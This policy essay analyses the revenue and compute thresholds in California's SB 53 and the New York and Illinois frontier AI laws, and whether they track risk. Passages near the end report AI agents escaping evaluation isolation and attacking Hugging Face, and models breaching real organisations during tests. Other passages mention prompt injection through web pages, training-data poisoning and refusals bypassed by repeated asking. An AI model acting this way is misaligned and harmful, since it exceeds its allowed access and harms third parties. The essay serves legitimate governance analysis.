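Large frontier developers must do all this too, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the obligations apply only to them. They must publish a frontier AI framework, a plan covering ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. They must follow the plan, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Their transparency reports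 must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Developers that meet the revenue test must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also give employees a way to submit warnings anonymously.

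This division matters most for a model that its developer does not release. The transparency report is due only on deployment, which means making the model available to outsiders. A developer that uses its model only for its own research, and has no other business or wealthy affiliate, will have little revenue. It therefore stays in the lower tier and does not have to give the state a transparency report or any account of internal use. Unless an incident occurs, the state may never learn that the model exists.

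### The penalty gap

The act's civil penalty does not cover the lower tier's reporting duties. Under section 22757.15, it applies to "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer with no affiliates and revenue of $400 million that hides a fatal incident has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot recover this penalty from it.

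Law firms' summaries differ on which developers face penalties. Clifford Chance's *SB 53 California Sets Standards for AI Transparency* (2025) describes noncompliant "frontier developers" in general as subject to penalties, which is broader than the statute. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) and a summary by ZwillGen correctly limit penalties to large frontier developers.

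The gap may be a drafting accident. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a revenue condition, then $100 million, to SB 53's definition of a "large developer". *More on SB 53*, a critical commentary, described the bill at one stage as applying only to companies above a revenue threshold. A penalty clause written for such a bill would name only large developers, and the drafters may not have revisited it when they added duties for smaller ones. But New York and Illinois later copied the limit on penalties, so legislators there either accepted it or did not notice it.

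Smaller developers still face some enforcement. An employee with the protection described above can sue any frontier developer in California for retaliation, whatever its revenue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the developer to stop and award attorney's fees. So a small developer that makes a false safety statement faces no fine under the act, but a risk manager fired for reporting the statement can sue. A startup may have no more than one or two employees in such a role.

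SB 53 also preserves remedies under other laws. The attorney general could try suing under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices. A defendant would reply that the legislature chose to penalise only large developers, and it's hard to predict which argument would win.

A single penalty, even at the maximum, is less than 0.2 percent of the combined annual revenue of a large developer and its affiliates.

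### Three cases of timing and ownership

Suppose a frontier developer sells $200 million of services in 2026, and its 2027 sales pass $500 million in March. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the developer becomes large on 1 January 2028, nine months later, by which time it may have sold $2 billion or more. If its sales had passed $500 million on 30 December, it would have become large two days later. SB 53 has no grace period, so the developer needs a framework on 1 January, possibly before it has closed its accounts for 2027.

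A company that already meets the revenue test becomes a large frontier developer on the day it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold, because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started such a run. For example, a manufacturer that had sales of $50 billion last year and begins a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 10 May is a large frontier developer from that day.

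SB 53 doesn't specify the date on which to identify affiliates, so it is less clear how the test applies to acquisitions. Suppose a startup has trained a frontier model and had $30 million in revenue in 2026, and a company with 2026 revenue of $40 billion buys it on 1 June 2027. The buyer is now an affiliate of the startup. On the more natural reading, the startup and its present affiliates had revenue of $40.03 billion in 2026, so the startup is large from the day of the sale. Its lawyers could argue that the two companies did not have that revenue "collectively" in 2026, when neither owned the other, and that the startup stays in the lower tier until January 2028. The same uncertainty applies when a company sells its AI laboratory, which on the more natural reading could drop into the lower tier at once.

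The result may be different if the buyer takes only the model. To be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. The buyer did not train this one, so on a literal reading it is not a frontier developer unless it has trained another. The startup is still a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low to make it a large one. A buyer with $40 billion in revenue could then sell access to the model without a framework. New York's original act would have made a buyer of all rights to the model the large developer, but lawmakers left that rule out of the amended version.

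Suppose a technology company with revenue of $300 billion owns 30 percent of a startup that has trained a frontier model and sold $40 million of services. All $300 billion counts if the stake gives the company control of the startup. Otherwise none of it counts, and the startup is in the lower tier. SB 53 does not count an investor's revenue in proportion to its stake. The startup therefore has a reason to offer large investors non-voting shares, though it may have other reasons to do so.

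### Anthropic as a check

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a real case close to the March example. In its 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, it disclosed revenue of $386 million for 2024 and $4,585 million for 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. SB 53 was not yet in force in 2025. If it had been, and if Anthropic had by then begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, the company would have been in the lower tier all year because its own 2024 revenue was $114 million below the threshold.

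Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025 was $1,163 million. At an even pace, it would have passed $500 million in the third week of March, but sales were rising, so the real date was probably later, perhaps in April. For the remaining eight months or so of the year, Anthropic would not have had to provide a framework or summaries of its risk assessments, and the attorney general could not have sought the act's penalty if the company had failed to report an incident.

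Anthropic did have resources. The same filing showed an operating loss of about $3 billion for 2024, nearly eight times its revenue that year. Anthropic would have counted as large for all of 2025 under the $100 million threshold in the July 2025 version of the bill. But the act took effect in January 2026, when the relevant year was 2025, so the delay had no practical effect on it.

If Amazon had controlled Anthropic in 2025, Amazon's revenue would have put Anthropic far over the threshold. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, using notes that convert into shares, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). But Amazon seems unlikely to have had control. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that after the listing, Amazon was to own 14.7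 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.7 percent, all in non-voting shares.

Anthropic's founders were to hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust could elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. These arrangements are for after the company's listing, so they are only indirect evidence about 2024.

The two investors also have influence as suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and about $114.5 billion on Google's, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. Contracts of that size may give a supplier a lot of bargaining power, but they probably would not amount to control under the securities definition, because bargaining power is not the power to direct Anthropic's management.

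### The same test in New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 use California's test, so the same questions about revenue and control arise in all three states. The main differences are in the duties and penalties attached to the test.

| | California SB 53 | New York, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who faces the main civil penalties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
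| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Deadline for ordinary incident reports, both tiers | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement, large developers only | None | Renewed at least every two years | Renewed at least every year |
| Share of the regulator's costs, large developers only | None | Yes | Yes |
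| University exemption | None | Academic research on AI | None |
| Extra time after becoming large | None | None | 90 days, for the outside audit only |

In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, which should help the regulator identify affiliates. Neither state's act expressly requires the developer to state its revenue, although both regulators can ask for more information.

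Each regulator also publishes a list of the large developers that have filed. In California, a private company need not publish its revenue, so outsiders may have to infer from its published framework that it considers itself large. The lists make such companies easier to identify, but they omit any company that should have filed and didn't.

A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day in either state, or $365,000 for a full year. The penalty clauses apply to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines. But small developers probably don't risk a penalty, since only large frontier developers have to file.

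Large developers also pay "pro rata" shares of the cost of administering the two laws, but neither law gives the basis for dividing it. If administration costs $4 million a year and there are eight large developers, equal shares would be $500,000 each, and a developer with revenue of $510 million would pay as much as one with $300 billion. If shares were based on revenue, the smaller company would pay almost nothing.

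Enforcement against lower-tier developers is weakest in New York. The amended act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, and creates no private right to sue. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must file transparency reports and incident reports, but the act sets no penalty for failing to do so.

Illinois protects the relevant employees of every frontier developer from retaliation. But the engrossed text, the version the Senate passed, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law and lacks the new right to sue that California gives employees. Illinois also requires an anonymous reporting channel for employees of large developers. California's SB 53 already requires the same channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to officers and directors, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois channel as an advance on California's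 approach.

The amended New York act keeps the exemption for academic research at universities and also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a state-backed partnership that provides computing for research. California and Illinois have no equivalent exemptions, so a private university with $3 billion in revenue from tuition, grants and hospitals would be a large frontier developer there if it trained a frontier model. Illinois makes a smaller allowance for research. Its definition of deployment excludes access given to outsiders mainly for research on a model, so such access does not trigger a transparency report.

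In Illinois, the duty to hire an outside auditor begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first becomes large, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million during 2028 becomes large on 1 January 2029 and must begin annual audits on 1 April. But it needs its framework and disclosure statement on 1 January. A careful company would file the statement in December, before it knew its final revenue for the year.

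## Which developers the tests include and omit, and whether that follows risk

Published estimates suggest that the compute threshold currently determines which developers owe the full duties, and that the financial conditions exclude almost no additional developers. The developers that appear to have passed 10^26 operations also have revenues over $500 million, at least when their affiliates' revenue is included. DeepSeek, Mistral and most other smaller developers don't owe the full duties because their models seem to have used too little compute. A revenue test could exempt a well-funded laboratory that has a powerful model and no sales, but the estimates include no model from such a laboratory.

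Revenue could be relevant to a safety law because it predicts how dangerous a developer's models are, or because it predicts whether the developer can afford to comply. The evidence from 2026 supports the second reason better than the first.

### Eleven developers

Most leading developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated it in mid-2025 for models above 10^25 operations, and a later Epoch data set runs to May 2026. The table gives the latest estimate for each developer. Epoch labels its least certain figures "speculative".

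Only Anthropic's revenue figure comes from a company filing. The other revenue entries are approximate, but no result depends on the exact amount. "Likely" is a judgement based on the company having released stronger models since the estimate and having the resources to pass the threshold. No published figure shows whether it has done so.

| Developer | Latest compute estimate (operations) | Annual revenue | SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act | Full duties under the revenue test |
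|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | Billions of dollars | Likely | Likely |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | $4.6 billion in 2025 | Likely | Likely |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 1.6 × 10^25 | Hundreds of billions (Alphabet) | Likely | Likely |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25 (preliminary) | Over $100 billion | Likely | Likely |
| xAI | Grok 4: 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | Billions, with affiliates | Yes | Yes |
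| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | Over $100 billion | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2: 2.1 × 10^25 | Unclear | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2: 4.2 × 10^24 | Unpublished | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | GLM-4.7: 4.4 × 10^24 | Well under $500 million | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5: 5.8 × 10^24 | Unpublished | Unlikely | Unlikely |
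| Safe Superintelligence | None | Little or none | Unknown | No, unless an affiliate has the revenue |

The "yes" for xAI is based mainly on an older model, Grok-3, which Epoch estimated took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, an estimate it graded as high-precision. On the base-case assumptions used earlier for an H100 run, a run of that size would cost about $810 million. It would cost less than $100 million only if the price of a chip-hour fell below about 31 cents, so Grok-3 would have met SB 1047's cost condition. The revenue test does not exempt xAI as a young company, because Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards the total.

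SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act share a column because they appear to give the same result for every developer listed. Only New York's rule on distilled models might have produced a different result. DeepSeek-V3.2 would have cost about $7.4 million at the same chip prices, above New York's $5 million minimum. If DeepSeek had distilled it from another company's frontier model, the act could have treated it as a frontier model. But to be covered, DeepSeek would still have had to spend over $100 million in total on such models, enough for fourteen at that price.

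If Epoch's estimate is right, GPT-5 cost about $116 million under the base-case assumptions, which is above SB 1047's dollar threshold, but it used only two-thirds of the computing in the bill's threshold. SB 1047 required both conditions and therefore would not have covered GPT-5, though a rule that required either one would have. OpenAI's place in the table therefore depends on other models for which nobody outside the company has good figures.

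### Whether any model has passed 10^26

Published accounts disagree on whether the laws cover any developers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the threshold "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs" and concludes that no current foundation model meets it, but it also counts about five to eight companies under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

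Those two statements are hard to reconcile. A company's revenue matters only if the company has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. If no company had done so, there would be no large frontier developers. Brookings seems to treat meeting the revenue condition as enough on its own to bring a company under the law.

The claim about orders of magnitude is also wrong on Epoch's figures. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used about a fifth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. Grok-3 used more than four times the threshold. Epoch based its Grok-3 estimate on the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Musk, not on the model's performance.

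Many of the other estimates do depend on that inference. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores and the compute other models needed to reach them. On models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It produced Epoch's figure of 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, and an error of that size in either direction gives a range from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, which includes the threshold. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch's reasoning supports anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

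Epoch's May 2026 data give no compute figures for four newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. The developers know their own totals, so they can still comply, but without public figures it is difficult for anyone else to say that a particular company should have complied and didn't.

### A laboratory with investors and no customers

The revenue condition can change the result only for a developer that has already passed 10^26 operations. Safe Superintelligence is the clearest candidate in the table. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024. It has raised billions of dollars from investors, and it planned to sell nothing until it had built a system far more capable than people. It has not published its training compute, so whether it has a frontier model is unknown.

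Such a laboratory could afford one. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 5.7 × 10^26 operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4. The laboratory would not need its own data centres, because cloud companies rent out some of the computing that the major AI laboratories do not use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

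SB 1047 would have covered the laboratory before it began a training run of that size. The original RAISE Act would have classed the laboratory as a large developer, although the main duties arose when it deployed the model. Under the revenue test, the laboratory stays in the lower tier, and the state may receive no document from it if it releases nothing.

The affiliate rule could close this gap in some cases. The law firm Steptoe says affiliates may include major investors. An investor can qualify only if it controls the laboratory, however, and large technology companies have so far tended to take minority stakes in AI developers.

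Whether revenue predicts danger among frontier developers can be tested directly only by comparing high-revenue and low-revenue developers that have passed the compute threshold, and the published estimates include no low-revenue developers above it. Evidence about smaller developers below the compute threshold still bears on the general claim that money and dangerous capability go together, but the compute condition excludes those developers whatever the revenue threshold.

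### Why money might follow risk

The simplest argument for a financial test is that the strongest models are expensive. Developers need computing for experiments and serving customers as well as for the final training run, and a company with large revenues can buy more computing for all three. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Anthropic's models have also been stronger than theirs.

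Testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) fits this pattern. The strongest models have consistently been closed-weight (the developer keeps the parameters private and sells access) since AISI began tracking cyber capabilities in 2023, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Most companies that sell access to such models have large revenues.

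Total revenue is a crude measure of this. In 2025, Meta's revenue, almost all from advertising, was dozens of times Anthropic's. Yet on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 in 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156. Alibaba is also very rich, and its Qwen3-Max scored 145. The revenue test doesn't have to rank Meta and Anthropic correctly, because it only separates companies above $500 million from those below. But a large company can meet the test by selling clothes or advertisements, and that revenue is not evidence about its models.

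Revenue might also indicate how many people a failure could hurt. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use daily. An attacker might hide instructions in web pages that its agents read, or plant material in its training data that makes it malfunction later. Many organisations would then fail in the same way at once, even if the model had no special ability to design weapons.

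That is a good reason to watch companies with many customers, but it only partly fits SB 53. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's help with weapons of mass destruction, its escape from control, and serious crimes or cyberattacks it carries out without meaningful human oversight. A failure that corrupts millions of business records would cause great harm but might not fall into any of these categories. The argument from reach also depends on users being the source of danger, but a laboratory can lose control of a model it has never sold.

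A third argument is that rich companies can pay for safeguards. This is true, but it concerns a company's ability to pay rather than the risk its models pose. If money buys better monitoring and security, then the richer developer's model should be the less dangerous of two equally capable models.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote the fullest case for making the company the object of regulation. They start from a weakness in measuring models by training compute, which leaves out the computing a model uses while answering. The performance of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, depended partly on reasoning at length before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold.

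They then argue that some of the worst risks do not come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a powerful new training method, allowing a foreign government to steal it and train its own models. It might fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination. In one of their examples, a highly capable agent lacks sensitive biological data, and a much weaker model in the same company has it. Both could be found acceptable under a rule that requires each model to be examined separately.

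Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI service resembles a financial product more than a medicine, because its developer keeps changing the model, its safeguards and the software around it. A pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can examine it as a product. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it mismanages something else, so regulators supervise the bank.

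The analogy is weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Once a developer has published the parameters, it can't recall the copies or monitor how people use them. Good management before release still matters, but supervising the company afterwards does little about the copies, so in that respect an open-weight model is more like the pill.

The argument also supports company-wide duties better than it supports a revenue test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example trigger is annual spending on AI research and development, which a laboratory with investors but no customers could meet. They also mention a test that combines 10^26 operations with a minimum level of spending, and call designs that mix the two approaches a possible intermediate step. SB 53 has roughly that structure, with revenue in place of spending. It puts several company-wide duties on large developers,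 including internal governance and security for unreleased weights, but a company with no frontier model has none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

They accept that company-based regulation could cover too few developers. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier might help many people make biological weapons. They think regulating the leading companies would still be necessary then but might not be enough, and they say they have no very good answer for the developers left out.

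### Small, specialised and distilled models

Governor Newsom rejected the training-cost approach in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), objecting that the bill focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models" and could give the public a false sense of security. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system and would hold large models to stringent standards even for basic functions.

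Governor Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law keeps the 10^26 threshold, so his objection that smaller models may be just as dangerous applies to it at least as well. It also covers only foundation models, which leaves out specialised models of any size. Its lighter duties reduce the concern about burdening harmless uses, but not the concern about small models.

Epoch's search for large models supports Newsom's point about specialised models. Epoch looked for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore have missed every specialised biology model that Epoch knew of in 2025, however useful such a model might be to someone designing a pathogen. Falling below the threshold doesn't show whether any of those models was dangerous.

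General models in Epoch's data can have similar abilities despite large differences in training compute. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 after training it with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a seventeenth of the threshold. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147 and used perhaps 86 times as much compute, though that estimate is speculative. The scores' margins of error overlap, so the two models were probably about equally capable. If Grok 4's abilities in July 2025 were a reason for concern under the frontier law, Kimi K2.5's should have been too six months later.

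Distillation adds to the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release. Epoch thinks OpenAI's mini models probably used less than 10^25 operations. SB 53 has no separate provision for distilled models, so a developer, whatever its revenue, can train one from scratch below the compute threshold and release it without a transparency report for that model.

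The California Legislature acknowledged part of this in SB 53's findings. In finding (k), it aimed at "the very most advanced" systems and sought to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. In finding (n), it accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier could later pose catastrophic risk, and that the state might then need another law. Because either condition is enough, finding (n) includes a small company at the frontier, such as a pre-revenue laboratory, which finding (k) does not mention.

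The findings do not specify how the legislature would recognise that moment. SB 53 also produces little evidence about it, because the act only encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents with their smaller models. It does not require any reports from a developer that has never passed 10^26 operations.

Legislative staff explained the revenue condition in different ways. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in 2025 that it was adding the original $100 million threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". In a later analysis, the committee described the bill as aimed at "the most powerful and expensive models" and identified their developers by high compute and revenues over $500 million. This description assumes that developers of the most powerful models have high revenues, which the committee's stated reason for the amendment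 did not require.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch's index. The difference in ability was still noticeable at 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

Cyber capability is more relevant to SB 53 than a general index, because a cyberattack is one of the routes to catastrophe that the act covers. In July 2026, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from those suitable for a technically trained novice to those needing deep expertise. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

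AISI also ran the models in a simulated corporate network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest model of its time, so AISI's overall range of 4 to 7 months understates V4-Pro's lag on this test. The network had no active defenders, and AISI treats the result as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

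Two other sets of tests gave broadly similar results. CAISI, which evaluates models for the US government at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities to those of Opus 4.6 and its overall capabilities to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. In its full assessment, CAISI judged the model still significantly less capable in cyber than the strongest closed US models. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index.

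More money does seem to give developers a lead, though a short one. That is a problem for a test based on the previous year's revenue, because a developer whose sales pass $500 million in March joins the upper tier only nine months later. Open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, so by then they may have matched the models that developer had in March.

Developers' revenues differ much more than their models' capabilities. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2026) says GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Moonshot has roughly 300 employees. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek* reports that early assessments put Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the top models. Customers also pay for reliability, support and trust, so revenue would be an imperfect measure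 of capability even if every developer charged the same price.

Safeguards may matter more than the remaining capability gap. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models CAISI compared it with. A determined attacker may prefer a model that is six months behind but has weak safeguards to a better one whose developer watches for misuse and can close the attacker's account.

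The weaker models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could make about 11 attempts with Opus and 840 with V4-Pro. More attempts help with attacks that succeed occasionally, but not with attacks that require a step the model can't complete.

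None of this establishes that the moment in finding (n) has arrived. In April 2026, AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump. If the previous lag held, open-weight models would make that jump between August and November 2026. Epoch's October result suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite made it, if the lag is counted back from the model's release, which was no later than August.

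Polls by Epoch and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls can reveal a wave of ordinary fraud but are almost no help in estimating the chance of a rare attack on a power grid.

Open-weight models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Any decision to extend the state laws to such models would have to account for those benefits. The same article reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models do not so far appear to cover open-weight ones, so federal policy did not seem to be filling the gap in the state laws.

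### Agents that reached outside systems

The attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence from 2026 that large companies are the right ones to regulate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages during a cybersecurity evaluation that should have isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats incidents of this general kind as proof that risks once thought hypothetical are now documented.

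OpenAI and Anthropic both have far more than $500 million in revenue, so these cases fit the theory that developers with more revenue pose more risk. But the two companies also run many tests and publish some of the failures. Suppose one test in 500 goes wrong at every developer. A company that runs 5,000 tests a year should expect ten incidents, while a startup that runs 50 has about a one in ten chance of having any. The company would then have a longer record of incidents because it ran more tests, even if its models were no more dangerous than the startup's.

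Developers also differ in what they disclose. SB 53 would probably not have required a report in either case, because its narrow definition of a critical safety incident usually excludes a break-in that injures nobody. Outsiders therefore depend largely on voluntary disclosure, so the absence of known cases at small developers is weak evidence that none have occurred.

These incidents weaken one argument for a revenue test because they happened during evaluations and involved no customers. A laboratory with no sales also runs evaluations and could make the same configuration error. A regulator can learn from sales how many people use a model, but that number has no bearing on whether a developer has isolated its tests properly.

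An attack on that scale might still require money, since 1,200 agents need a lot of computing, but this seems a low barrier. If each agent had used as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as one of AISI's long runs, the tokens would have cost about $102,000 at Opus prices, though actual usage may have been very different. Training a model capable of such an attack costs vastly more than running the agents, but a laboratory that had raised $1 billion could pay for both.

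### Ability to comply

The evidence linking revenue to a developer's ability to comply is easier to accept. According to Caputo (2025), one attraction of compute-based rules is that they place burdens on big companies, which can best bear them, rather than on users. Adding a revenue test strengthens that effect. A company with $500 million in sales can hire people to write a safety framework and test its models for dangerous biological knowledge, even if it loses money overall.

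Caputo also sees growing evidence that developers' reliance on larger initial training runs to improve models is ending. Under that approach, regulators could use training compute to estimate roughly how capable a model would be and to identify which large companies to watch. If progress comes increasingly from methods that need less training, high compute will no longer identify all the developers of dangerous models. A revenue condition can limit the full duties to companies able to bear them, but it doesn't identify developers that the compute threshold misses.

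A developer with less than $500 million in revenue may still have ample means. In 2024, Anthropic could sustain an operating loss far larger than its revenue, and a pre-revenue laboratory with $1 billion in the bank is in a similar position. For these companies, investment is a better guide than sales to what they can afford. Anthropic had also published its first voluntary safety framework in 2023. According to SB 53's finding (l), the major developers had already adopted such frameworks as an industry practice.

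Almost every company that the revenue test covers can comply, so its main error is to exempt some companies that could comply too. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to avoid overburdening small firms. But the test falls short if the purpose is to reach every developer with a dangerous model and the means to manage it, because it omits developers that spend investors' money on a frontier model before they have customers.

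A developer's ability to reduce risk also depends on how it releases its model. AISI explains that monitoring, filters on dangerous requests and bans on abusive users all require control over access, which the developer gives up when it publishes the weights. People who have the weights can often reverse training that taught the model to refuse. Alibaba has more money than Anthropic, but it still could not withdraw an open-weight model after release. Before release, it could afford to write a framework, test the model thoroughly and decide not to publish it.

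A company that can comply may still do little. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety commitments over the past two years. ARI has an interest in showing that voluntary commitments fail, and a company may sometimes have a good reason to revise one. But all three developers had the money to keep their commitments, so their revenue did not predict whether they would.

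## Whether the tests protect small firms

California's legislators said they added SB 53's revenue condition to spare small startups, but few small startups could afford enough computing power to meet the compute condition. The revenue condition mainly helps well-funded developers with low sales. It would also protect ordinary small firms if anyone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model counted as a frontier developer, but that reading of the act is doubtful. Complying with the act's duties seems to cost little compared with a frontier training run, although the published estimates are poor.

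### Which startups needed sparing

In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a $100 million revenue condition, which it said would avoid over-burdening smaller startups. The best argument against this reason is in the same document, where the bill's author says that companies over the compute threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The bill also contained a finding that the threshold "captures only highly resourced developers". If so, the threshold already excluded small startups without a revenue condition. The amendments that added the condition also seem to have deleted this finding, since they reletter the findings after it, and the enacted act contains nothing similar.

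The committee also presented the revenue condition as a response to the expert working group that Governor Newsom convened after his veto. The group had warned that training compute works best as an easy first screen for developers that may deserve closer scrutiny. A revenue condition is an odd response to that warning, since revenue does not measure what a developer's models can do.

The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), gives the revenue condition better support elsewhere. It suggests that a state that wants to encourage startups could exempt small businesses by headcount or revenue, and it notes that small companies may lack the staff to comply. Headcount addresses that concern more directly than revenue does. SB 53 treats a developer with 60 employees and $600 million in sales as large, though it might struggle to find people for the work. A developer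 with 600 employees, $2 billion from investors and no sales is exempt from the heavier duties even though it has enough staff to handle them.

Lawyers described the earlier training-cost tests in similar terms. Covington's blog Inside Global Tech said SB 1047's $100 million condition was a way to exclude small companies' models, and the National Law Review wrote that New York's original threshold deliberately excluded startups and academic researchers. Both cost tests did exclude these groups, but the threshold of 10^26 operations already excluded them. Under the base-case assumptions used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $175 million, and it costs more than $50 million even with favourable choices of number format and price.

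The developers that gain from SB 53's revenue condition must therefore have obtained computing worth at least tens of millions of dollars while earning little revenue. Some are laboratories funded by investment. Others are growing so fast that last year's revenue is out of date. A nonprofit institute that trains a model on donated computing could also benefit. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published before New York's governor had decided on the original bill, pointed out that a spending test, unlike a revenue test, would apply to developers that train on a large scale but generate no revenue.

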